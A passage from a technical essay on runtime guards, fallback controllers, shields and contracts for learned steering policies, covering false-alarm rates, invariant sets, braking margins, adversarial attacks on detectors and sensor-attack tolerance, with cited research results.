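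Each additional limit also makes false alarms on familiar images more likely. For one neuron, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/(n + 1) with n independent training images, as with the recorded speeds. For 84 neurons and 10,000 images, the chance that at least one neuron is outside its range can be as high as 1.7%, or about 20 alarms a minute at 20 images a second. Adding limits on the 83 differences between neighbouring neurons could double that. Widening all the ranges slightly would reduce alarms but make the proof harder again. The paper on the Audi network gives no alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether the car could drive for an hour without interruption with an envelope tight enough for the proof.

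#### What the proof is about

The property also has to matter. Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, as long as the values stay inside the envelope. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in such a bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. A car that drives straight on in a bend leaves its lane, so the property they proved is well short of lane keeping.

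Even that property contains a phrase that no one can define in pixels, "the road bends to the right". A small additional network, trained for this purpose, therefore reads the same late layer and outputs whether the road bends to the right. The proof covers the images for which this network outputs yes. If the road bends to the right but the network outputs no, the proof doesn't apply, and the guard raises no alarm as long as the values are inside the envelope.

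Cheng and colleagues handle this by making the guarantee probabilistic. If such wrong answers occur on 1% of all images, the guarantee holds with a probability of 99%. But measuring the 1% requires labelled images from some distribution, and the figure may not hold for other distributions. The guarantee therefore still depends on the training distribution, although the proof seemed to have removed that dependence. For example, an image taken at dusk may lie inside the envelope while the additional network fails to recognise the bend.

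The approach failed for some conditions. An additional network trained to recognise traffic in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the late layers no longer contained that information.

A simpler guard could provide much of the same protection. If the property concerns only the steering angle, the software can check the angle directly. If it concerns bends to the right, the software can run the additional network during the drive and raise an alarm whenever that network detects a right bend and the steering points far to the left. With the proof, a reviewer knows before the drive that no accepted image will produce the forbidden combination, and needs to worry only about how often the envelope triggers an alarm. The envelope is still a condition on private quantities inside the network, so the good-faith rule requires the makers to publish a function that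 tests it.

### An alarm that only withdraws the promise

We avoid most of these difficulties if we read an alarm as meaning only that the makers no longer promise anything about the policy's action on this image, which is all that a false precondition means in Meyer's scheme. Read this way, an alarm doesn't imply that the image came from another distribution, that the policy will fail, or that anyone made a mistake.

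An alarm on an ordinary noon image is then a moment when the vehicle has to do without its policy, and no longer an incorrect statement about the image. The makers can count such moments and try to reduce them. An operator would want the contract to limit them too, because otherwise the makers could keep their promise with a guard that raises an alarm on every image.

The makers have to justify the absence of an alarm rather than the alarm itself, because the promise applies whenever the guard raises no alarm. They need evidence that the policy steers well on the images the guard accepts. An envelope with a proof provides that evidence, at least for the property they proved. If the guard is a threshold on a confidence or feature score, they have average results on familiar images. A guard that also accepts more than half of the unfamiliar images extends the promise to inputs that those results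 don't cover.

We can also now decide who is at fault for the alarm at dusk. If the calling code obeys the guard, the alarm is an ordinary event and not a violation of the image clause. If the code ignores the alarm and steers with the policy's angle, it has a bug, even if the vehicle stays in its lane. The operator broke the daylight clause by sending the vehicle out at dusk, regardless of how the code responds or whether the detector raises an alarm.

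## Keeping the precondition true while the controller runs

Unlike a square-root routine, a steering policy influences its next input, because its action moves the vehicle and the camera moves with it. Whether the precondition is true at one call therefore depends partly on the policy's previous action.

### Invariant sets

The proofs behind control envelopes used an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. To write this as a condition on a single step, let C be the set, π(s) the controller's action in state s, and f(s, a) the state that follows s after action a. Then C is invariant if

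f(s, π(s)) ∈ C for every s in C.

Hoare's 1969 paper gives the same rule for program loops. If one pass preserves a condition, the condition still holds after any number of passes.

Suppose that at each step the imaginary vehicle's policy removes a tenth of the sideways distance p from the lane's centre, while wind and tyre slip add at most 5 cm in either direction. The next distance is 0.9p + w, with w between −0.05 and 0.05 metres. From half a metre out, the vehicle can get no farther than 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5 metres, so the set |p| ≤ 0.5 is invariant:

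|p| ≤ 0.5 {one pass through the steering loop} |p| ≤ 0.5

If the policy's precondition is that the vehicle is within half a metre of the centre, it only needs to be tested at the first call. A stricter condition can be harder to maintain. The set |p| ≤ 0.4 is not invariant, because a vehicle at p = 0.4 can move to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.41.

Where the motion is random, one can only require each step to stay in C with at least some probability γ, as Scarbro and Mangal (2026) do in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. The guaranteed probability of staying in C for H steps is then γ^H. At 20 steps a second, with γ = 0.999, this falls to 30% after one minute. Staying in C for an hour with 99% probability requires a failure probability of at most about one in seven million per step.

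An invariant set of positions ensures only part of the image clause. It keeps the camera near where the training images were taken, but images taken there at dusk may still differ from them because the lighting has changed.

### Small errors and unfamiliar inputs

The example assumed that the policy steers equally well everywhere in the set. A policy that copies a human driver may not, because good drivers rarely visit the edge of the lane. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do. Say the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step on the inputs that the human meets. After its first mistake, it may be somewhere the human never went, and in the worst case it makes a mistake at every later step. A first mistake at step t of T then costs all the remaining steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

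ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01% and a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps, a policy that received only familiar inputs would make 0.12 mistakes on average. The bound for a policy that never recovers is 72, and doubling the drive roughly quadruples it. If the policy always returns to familiar inputs within k steps, the bound is about εTk, which grows only in proportion to T. Bojarski and colleagues' shifted training images serve to teach this recovery. If the car recovers within their two seconds, or 40 steps, the bound falls to about 5.

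Scarbro and Mangal distinguish this kind of shift from a change in the surroundings. A new policy changes how often the vehicle is in each state, but not which images a given state produces, whereas fog does change those images. A policy can therefore make a precondition on the image false in clear weather, with no fault in the camera or the calling code, by steering the vehicle to where the view is unfamiliar.

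Meyer's rule would blame the caller for this, which is unreasonable because the calling code only carried out the policy's commands. It would also excuse the makers when the policy drifts until the image becomes unfamiliar, since the guarantee would lapse just before the wheel crosses the line. The makers can prevent this by adding the invariant to the postcondition. The contract then guarantees that a vehicle within half a metre of the centre will still be within half a metre at the next call, provided that wind and slip move it by no more than 5 cm. A drift to 0.6 metres on a calm day is then the makers' bug, while a gust that pushes the vehicle 20 cm sideways violates the assumption about the environment. Telling these cases apart afterwards requires a log of the vehicle's position and steering, and preferably a wind measurement.

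### A policy with a fallback

An exception that ends the steering program leaves a moving vehicle without control. Catching the exception and retrying doesn't help, because the same image gives the same result, and at 20 steps a second the vehicle travels 75 cm before a new one arrives. The program therefore needs a fallback action chosen in advance.

The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. For the vehicle, these are the learned policy, the fallback controller and the guard. The fallback can be as crude as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls an aircraft and pulls it up, as in the automatic ground-collision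 avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The design depends on three sets of states:

- the *safe set* contains the states that meet every safety requirement
- the *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system in the safe set from then on
- the *trigger set* contains the states in which the guard hands control to the fallback

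A moving vehicle can be in a safe state but already unable to avoid an unsafe one, so the recoverable set is usually smaller than the safe set. The trigger set has to include every recoverable state from which one more step under the policy could end outside the recoverable set. If it does, a vehicle that starts in a recoverable state never leaves the recoverable set, however badly the policy behaves. This argument doesn't depend on a particular policy, so the makers can retrain or replace theirs without repeating the proof.

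That independence is easy to lose. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a guard that has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting any single bad action. If a planner may keep proposing actions until one passes, and the guard's errors are independent, the probability that at least one bad action gets through is 40% after ten bad proposals and 92% after fifty. The paper proposes that the guard instead compute a whole set of actions in advance, with a bound on the probability that the set contains any bad one, which holds however many times the planner tries.

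### When the guard has to fire

Suppose a truck is parked in the vehicle's lane, g metres ahead. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 22.5 metres at 15 m/s. The safe set is every state with g above 0, and the recoverable set is every state with g of at least v²/10. If the guard switches to the fallback only at the edge of the safe set, the vehicle hits the truck before the fallback can slow it down.

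The edge of the recoverable set is too late as well, because the brakes do not act at once. The image may be 0.05 seconds old and take another 0.05 to process, the guard runs only every 0.05 seconds, and the brakes might need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. In those 0.35 seconds the vehicle covers up to 5.25 metres. The trigger set therefore has to contain every state with

g ≤ v²/10 + 0.35v

which is 27.75 metres at top speed.

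| Distance to the truck when the guard fires | Speed at the truck |
|---|---|
| 0 m (edge of the safe set) | 15 m/s |
| 10 m | 13.3 m/s |
| 22.5 m (edge of the recoverable set) | 7.2 m/s |
| 27.75 m (edge of the trigger set) | 0 |

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general form of this margin. The recoverable set shrinks by the fastest rate at which the state can change, multiplied by the length of a time step.

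Slow detection adds to the distance. Kang and Seo's off-road detector had a median delay of 3.7 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel another 55 metres. A guard that accumulates evidence over many frames may react quickly enough to falling dusk, but hardly to a parked truck.

A fixed margin allows for the worst action the policy could take. The guard can be less cautious if it predicts the next state from the command the policy has actually issued and fires only if that state would be unrecoverable. Nesti and colleagues say a guarantee requires this prediction, because one wrong command could otherwise take the system out of the recoverable set before the next check. They left the prediction out of their demonstration, in which a small network balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm, because computing time was tight and the situation never arose in their experiments.

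Their guard still shows how little computation a check on measured quantities can take. In less than half a microsecond, it computes one number from the two angles and their rates of change. The number is 0 when the pendulum is upright and 1 at the edge of a region from which the fallback can recover. The fallback takes over when the number reaches 1, and the network regains control only when the number falls below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly. The guard also switches to the fallback if the network's output is late. The round trip from sensor to network and back took up to 3.98 milliseconds, and the loop runs every 4 milliseconds.

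Nobody can calculate the true recoverable region of such a system exactly, so Nesti and colleagues used an ellipsoid inside it. They tested points on the ellipsoid's surface in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and the fallback worked from every point they tested. They note that these tests are not an absolute guarantee. An ellipsoid that is too small is safe but makes the guard fire needlessly. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the quality of any switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

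Some monitors replace the sharp boundary with a probability. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, describe a monitor that uses noisy observations to estimate the risk that a system will break its safety requirement within the next h steps. It raises an alarm when that risk exceeds a chosen level. Where the system's behaviour is uncertain, the monitor uses the highest risk consistent with its model, which causes more false alarms. For the braking vehicle, h would have to be at least 67 steps to cover the 0.35 seconds of delay and 3 seconds of braking, since a shorter forecast could show no risk until it was too late to stop.

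### The fallback's own precondition

A Simplex system's safety depends on its fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the safe controller and the switching logic must run correctly. The recoverable set is also, in effect, the fallback's precondition, and it depends on unstated assumptions, such as the dry road assumed in the 22.5-metre figure. If water halves the braking force, a vehicle that starts its emergency stop 27.75 metres from the truck still hits it at 10.6 m/s.

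Steering is harder than braking because a fallback that follows the lane has to know where the lane is. If it gets this from the camera, it relies on the image the guard has just rejected, and glare that causes errors in the policy may also cause them in a simpler lane detector. A fallback that ignores the camera and brakes in a straight line travels 22.5 metres blind. In a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, this takes it about 25 cm off course, which is probably fine, but with a radius of 100 metres it ends up 2.5 metres off course and out of its lane. The precondition of this fallback is therefore a nearly straight road, and the guard would have to stop the policy from entering a tight bend too fast for a blind stop.

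A separate sensor avoids the problem. On a wheeled rover, Nesti and colleagues gave the safe side a laser scanner that measures distances to walls and obstacles, while the network used the same distances plus a camera. They also ran the two sides in isolated virtual machines on one chip, so a crash or break-in on the network's side need not disable the fallback. Losing the scanner would still affect both sides. A laser scanner may also help little on an open road, where only paint marks the edge of the lane.

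### Checking the action instead of the input

A guard on the image determines whether the policy runs at all. A *shield* checks the policy's proposed action and blocks it if it could be unsafe. Given an invariant set C, Scarbro and Mangal's shield allows an action in state s if the next state will be in C with probability at least γ. The approaching-truck guard becomes a shield if it predicts the next state from the policy's command.

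| | Guard on the image | Shield on the action |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | the image and a record of the training images | the vehicle's state, a model of its motion and a safe set |
| Unfamiliar image, good action | alarm | passes |
| Familiar image, bad action | no alarm | blocks |
| Unfamiliar image that also hides the vehicle's true position | alarm | may pass a bad action |

The shield therefore intervenes when a policy steers towards a reflection, but not when it steers well at dusk. But the shield needs the vehicle's position. If that comes from the same camera the policy uses, the error that led the policy to propose a bad action may also lead the shield to approve it. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu argues for checking the perception network's estimates, because this can stop an error before it becomes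 an action.

One way to handle uncertain positions is to allow an action only if it is safe in every state that the image might represent. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn a network's single estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When no action is safe in every state in the set, the system is *stuck* and needs some other response.

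The guarantee again assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The shield violates this assumption because the calibration data came from an unshielded system taking random actions, and a shielded system visits different states. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new calibration data with the shield in place and repeating the process, but they have not shown that this restores the guarantee.

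Wan and colleagues prove that no cleverer check can get around ambiguous images entirely. Take two states that produce similar images, and an action that is right in one and dangerous in the other. Let α be the probability that the check admits something dangerous in the second state, β the probability that it refuses the good action in the first, and δ the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any observation or set of observations. Then

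α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose low sun whitens the image whether or not the truck is there, so much that δ is only 0.1. A check that lets the vehicle drive on towards the truck at most 1% of the time must also stop it at least 89% of the time when the road is clear. The vehicle can stay safe only by interrupting normal driving, for instance by slowing down, which is acceptable with or without the truck, or by handing over to its fallback.

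### Effects on the whole system

The taxiing aircraft has been the main test case for such guards. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns of neuron activity associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5° in TaxiNet's estimates, and had the guard reject images that produced those patterns. The guard accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images. TaxiNet's heading range was correct for 76% of the accepted images, compared with 70% of all images. Of the 1,983 rejected images, 1,143 had wrong heading estimates and 840 had correct ones, so the guard removed about a third of the heading errors. In a probabilistic model of the whole aircraft, the guard lowered the chance of leaving the taxiway.

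The interruptions seemed to do almost no harm. After a rejected image the system takes another, and it aborts only after ten rejections in a row. If each reading fails independently with a probability of 17.9%, that happens about 3 times in 100 million. But whatever spoils one real image is likely to spoil the next nine. The model also keeps the aircraft in place while it tries again, whereas the imaginary vehicle would travel 7.5 metres. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume throughout that conditions do not change, which excludes the situations where one might want a guard.

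The drawback is much clearer in Scarbro and Mangal's simulations of TaxiNet, which included 200 runs of 20 steps for each shield. They set each shield's threshold to give the fewest failures. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| What the shield uses | Left the safe range | Stuck | Completed 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| all estimates so far, with measured error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
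| all estimates so far, with the worst plausible error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield with the fewest failures never let the aircraft finish. Using earlier estimates helped a great deal, but even the best shield that did so failed in a quarter of the runs. The formal guarantee is weaker still, only a 36% chance of 20 safe steps at the strictest threshold tested (0.95 per step). TaxiNet's poor estimates cause much of the trouble. In a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identified the state, every shield completed 97% to 99% of runs at its best setting, and none got stuck.

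Contracts have also been applied to robots that take commands in plain language. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) have a language model list the hazards of a command, and fixed rules then accept the command, reject it or ask for more information. For each accepted command, the software assembles a contract with invariants that must hold throughout, guards that must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions. A monitor checks these around every action. After any violation, the robot halts and refuses all further actions.

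The system accepted 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones, but it made these decisions before the robot moved. Obi and colleagues report only that the run-time contracts were useful on a real robot, not how often the robot halted or should have halted. A permanent halt is a reasonable fallback for an arm fetching a towel, but it also requires that standing still be safe, a precondition that a vehicle moving at 15 m/s does not meet.

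The consequences of an alarm depend on whether the policy ever regains control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional Simplex design never returns control to the policy, so a single false alarm leaves the fallback running permanently. Their version returns control to the network and retrains it during operation to make further alarms rarer. Retraining invalidates a guard calibrated on the old network's activity, but not the recoverable set, which is a property of the fallback. The retrained policy may also take the vehicle to places where nobody has measured the guard's error rate.

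## Inputs chosen by an attacker

A missed-violation rate is an average over the harmful inputs that happen to occur, such as images with glare. An attacker who knows the guard can instead look for inputs that it misses. If a guard misses only one harmful image in a million, an attacker who finds that image can present it repeatedly, and the guard will miss every attack. The makers measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary images, so a guard with a false-alarm rate of 1% may detect all attacks or none.

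Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed how much a network's error rate can differ between unfamiliar inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker. They trained SelectiveNet, a network that can decline to answer, on eight lower-case handwritten letters. When they added upper-case letters to the test, it declined 46% of the images and its error rate was 0.8%. They then tested it on many near-copies of a few images that an ordinary classifier had misread. It declined only 24% of these, compared with 21% of ordinary letters, and its error rate was 77%.

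### What each kind of check lets through

The check 0 ≤ v ≤ 15 always rejects speeds outside that range, but an attacker can still supply a harmful value within it. If the vehicle is moving at 14 m/s and a corrupted sensor reports 5 m/s, the guard accepts the reading and the policy steers for the wrong speed. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong et al., 2024) cites a demonstration in which false speed readings misled a car's anti-lock brakes, which could make the driver lose control.

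A learned check has the same weakness, and its score can also be wrong for the image it receives. An *adversarial example* is an input close to a natural one that makes a network give a wrong answer. The score usually comes from a network too, so an attacker can look for an image that both misleads the policy and scores as familiar.

Testing whether such images exist requires an *adaptive* evaluation, in which the attack takes the detector into account. *TriScore* (2026) reports both adaptive and non-adaptive tests of its own detector, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. When the attack ignored the detector, 16% to 77% of the images were misclassified and undetected, depending on the network. When the attack took the detector into account, the share was 86% to 99%, and it was highest for the network that had the lowest share in the non-adaptive test.

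Researchers have repeatedly broken defences against adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined and concluded that the properties researchers had thought typical of adversarial examples were not. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that a later study examined thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and broke them all.

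The main defence that has continued to work is adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. It lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs and works poorly against other kinds of attack. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector for small photographs had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary tests and 0.00 under attack. With adversarial training, the figures were 0.87 and 0.70. For pictures of industrial defects, the AUROC under attack was only 0.15 even with adversarial training. *HALO* (2025) reports that a robust classifier doesn't have robust OOD detection unless its training also includes attacks on unfamiliar inputs.

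A detector can also seem effective because the attack used to test it was weak. *Learning to Verify* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to attack each detector directly, check that the attack stayed within its stated limits, and report how often the attack succeeded.

### Why detection is about as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting tampered images is equivalent to classifying them correctly, apart from a factor of two in perturbation distance and a great deal of computing time.

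In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around a natural image x if it answers correctly on x itself, and either answers correctly or rejects on every other image within ε of x. A robust classifier has to answer correctly on all of them. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier:

1. Run the detector on the image received, x̂. If it answers, return its answer.
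2. If it rejects, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return its answer for that image.

Suppose an attacker has changed x into x̂, moving it by at most ε/2. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x. The detector classifies that image instead of rejecting it, so the label must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2.

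For example, suppose each input is a single number, with 0 for a left bend and 10 for a right bend. A detector answers "left" up to 1, answers "right" from 9, and rejects everything between, so it is robust at distance 8. If an attacker changes 0 to 4, the detector rejects the input. A search of the inputs within 4 of it, from 0 to 8, then finds that the detector answers "left" for all the inputs it accepts, which is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

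The argument also works for a steering policy if "correct" means any angle that is acceptable for the original image.

Nobody could run this classifier, because searching all the images around x̂ is intractable for a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classification is limited by data, not by computing time. A claim of a robust detector therefore implies a claim of a robust classifier, which readers can compare with the best known classifiers. For example, the claimed accuracy of one detector was 75% against changes of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, but the best classifier known at the time achieved only 30% at that size. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a similar breakthrough in robust classification. Many of the detectors used only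 a simple statistical test on a network's features, and most of the evaluations used fixed attacks.

Results for classification and detection match closely when robustness is proved instead of measured. A provably robust classifier achieved 39% accuracy at one distance, and a provably robust detector achieved 37% at twice that distance.

These results don't prove that detection with little computation is impossible. Tramèr concedes that unlimited computing time might make better classifiers possible. The theorem also applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, and sticker size does not. Two small stickers in opposite corners each change a small patch of the image, but a single patch covering both has to be almost as large as the image. The evidence on stickers is only experimental, and it is mixed. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), adaptive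 attacks easily bypassed one defence and left another largely unaffected.

Extra computation at run time can sometimes help the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task with many valid answers per input and proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender who computes more after seeing the input is stronger than one who publishes a fixed model. However, a guard with 0.05 seconds per image has little time for such computation.

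### Learning when to decline

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a positive result. Their learner can limit its errors even on inputs that an all-knowing attacker has picked, without rejecting many ordinary inputs. It receives n labelled training examples and then a batch of n unlabelled test inputs. The attacker may have replaced any of these, knowing the training data, the correct rule and the learner's program. The learner, called Rejectron, works as follows:

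1. Fit a rule h to the training examples.
2. Look for another rule in the same class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeat from step 2 with the inputs that remain.
4. Stop when no such rule exists.

The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on unrejected inputs making up more than a share ε of the test set, the correct rule would qualify in step 2 and the program would continue. So when the program stops, the unrejected inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the test set. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Since the program never rejects a training example, it seldom rejects other inputs from the same distribution.

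With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors on the test inputs and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are both at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

where d, the VC dimension, measures how rich the class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every combination of yes-or-no answers. For d = 10 and δ = 1%, limiting both shares to 10% takes about 32,000 training examples and as many test inputs. Limiting them to 1% takes about 4.6 million of each. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/ε, while this needs 1/ε², and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can avoid that cost.

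The guarantee assumes that the correct rule is the same in training and in use, and that it belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The learner also has to see the test inputs as a batch before it answers. It may reject nearly all the inputs that the attacker replaced, and sometimes it should. If training contained only noon images, the learner could reject many images in a dusk batch even if no attacker had altered it. Klivans and colleagues related their batch test to this single-input task.

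*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) bounds how many mistakes a learner makes and how many ordinary inputs it rejects when inputs arrive one at a time. An attacker may insert any number of inputs into a stream of independent ordinary ones, and the learner finds out the right answer after each. With d = 10 and a stream of 72,000 inputs (an hour of the vehicle's images), a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs makes at most 389 mistakes and rejects at most two ordinary inputs on average. If it doesn't know the distribution and the attacker fixes the insertions in advance, both numbers are around 850 when balanced, ignoring constant factors. No learner can do much better in general. The vehicle's makers don't know the distribution, and their images aren't independent.

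*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to learned policies. A policy stops when other policies consistent with the training data would act differently. The theory covers a changed environment but not an attacker, and it requires recordings of an expert in that environment.

### When the guard's own measurements are false

The fallback guards in the previous section relied on true measurements of speed and distance. Suppose one of the vehicle's two speed sensors reports 5 m/s and the other 14 m/s, and either could be corrupt. The guard can detect the disagreement but can't determine which reading to use. With three sensors, of which at most one is corrupt, it can use the reading from two that agree.

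*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) generalises this to a guard that reads many channels over time, where an attacker controls up to q of them. The guard must keep the system safe while handing control to the fallback only in the trigger set. With noise-free measurements, it can do so if, after any 2q channels are removed, the readings of the others over time still determine whether the system is safe.

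If the condition fails, there is a safe history and an unsafe one whose true readings differ on at most 2q channels. When the unsafe history occurs, an attacker who controls half of those channels can make them match the safe one. The other half still fit the unsafe history, but they look just as they would if the system were safe and an attacker had corrupted them instead. Both explanations involve at most q corrupt channels and predict exactly the same readings. Any detector must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and will either miss the danger or interrupt a safe system. More computation or training data can't change this. (For an attack to succeed, the learned controller must also be able to drive the system into the unsafe history.)

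The doubling arises for the same reason as in Tramèr's theorem, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) also explains it using error-correcting codes.

Al-Eryani's reference system models a six-cell mobile network in which a learned controller balances the load. Six channels come from users' phones, which an attacker may own, and the rest are counters inside the base stations. The table shows how many corrupt channels the guard tolerates.

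| Trusted counters | If any channel may be corrupt | If only phone channels may be corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, knowing that the counters are trustworthy raises the number from two to six, because the three counters determine the state on their own and the guard can ignore every phone. Two counters can't determine the state on their own, and knowing that they are trustworthy doesn't raise the number. These results are for one small network, and the right number and placement of counters have to be calculated for each system.

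When the condition fails, a guard can still put safety first, as with ambiguous images, by handing over control if any state consistent with its readings is in the trigger set. In a simulated attack, this guard kept the load at or below 58% of the limit. A guard that relied on a single estimate chosen by the attacker never reacted, and the load reached 53 times the limit. Tan and colleagues use the same principle to choose individual actions.

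An attacker who can push the system to the edge of the trigger set can still choose when the guard hands control to the fallback, even if every measurement is accurate. For example, someone can stop the vehicle by parking a truck in front of it.

### Naming the trusted measurements

A contract should therefore state which measurements each clause relies on. The speed clause 0 ≤ v ≤ 15 could become a requirement that the median of three sensor readings is between 0 and 15 m/s and that at most one sensor is corrupt. Code can check the median, but the limit on corrupt sensors is an assumption about the environment. Someone has to be responsible for upholding it, for example by wiring the sensors separately. If the vehicle fails after an attacker corrupts one sensor, the makers have broken their promise, but the promise no longer applies if the attacker corrupts two, because the assumption is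 then false.

The image clause is harder to protect. Encryption or a digital signature can show that an image came from the camera, but an attacker can alter the road, and a working camera will record the result. Al-Eryani makes the same point about phones that accurately report conditions their owner has created. A contract that relies on the image must therefore assume that attackers cannot alter the scene, or use another measurement to check the vehicle's position.

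## Writing a contract when the valid domain is only partly known

A contract can include an assumption that no code can check, such as a limit on the number of corrupt sensors, but someone has to write it down. Researchers often leave out the assumptions that matter most for a vehicle that steers by camera. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, published between 2014 and 2024, and labelled each assumption by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model of the system and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions about how a neural network behaves, such as a limit on how fast its output can change, made up less than 6%.

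Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance. This matters because a proof about a model applies to a real vehicle only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. Someone who reuses a lane-keeping proof with a cheaper camera can't tell whether it still applies if the paper gave no limit on image noise. The survey cites a good example of a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones, a condition code can check by counting.

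Li and colleagues caution that their search favoured papers on modelling and verification, and that page limits may explain some of the gaps. They may also have counted some assumptions about sensors and networks under their broadest label, which covers how a paper represents the system mathematically. The true shares could therefore be somewhat higher.

### What standards ask makers to declare

The standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, specifies how to describe a road vehicle's operational design domain. It sorts operating conditions into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed). It does not cover how a vehicle should monitor these conditions.

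The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told aviation authorities in September that makers need evidence that an AI system works safely within its "declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask where the domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and how operators will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. Torens and Gupta (2025) summarise the certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be monitored in operation and checked against the training distribution. These checks are separate, because a wet road can be inside the training distribution but outside the declared domain.

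The guidance is still changing. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. The new draft adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A separate proposal from November 2025 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Both were still proposals in September 2026.

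*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidelines require makers to demonstrate complete coverage of the domain, with no critical gaps. This requirement is especially hard to meet. If a domain has ten variables and the makers divide each into five ranges, there are almost 10 million combinations, and testing each for one minute would take over 18 years. The tests would still miss any variable that nobody listed, such as the angle of the sun.

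*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into a domain for its learned part. Some researchers start from data instead. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this approach with the scenarios that the car industry uses. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) places a function around each recorded sample to measure how close other conditions are to it. The resulting domain depends only on the data, not on their order. But a domain built from recordings shows which conditions the vehicle has operated in, and the makers need separate evidence that the controller works in those conditions.

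### The case for partial specifications

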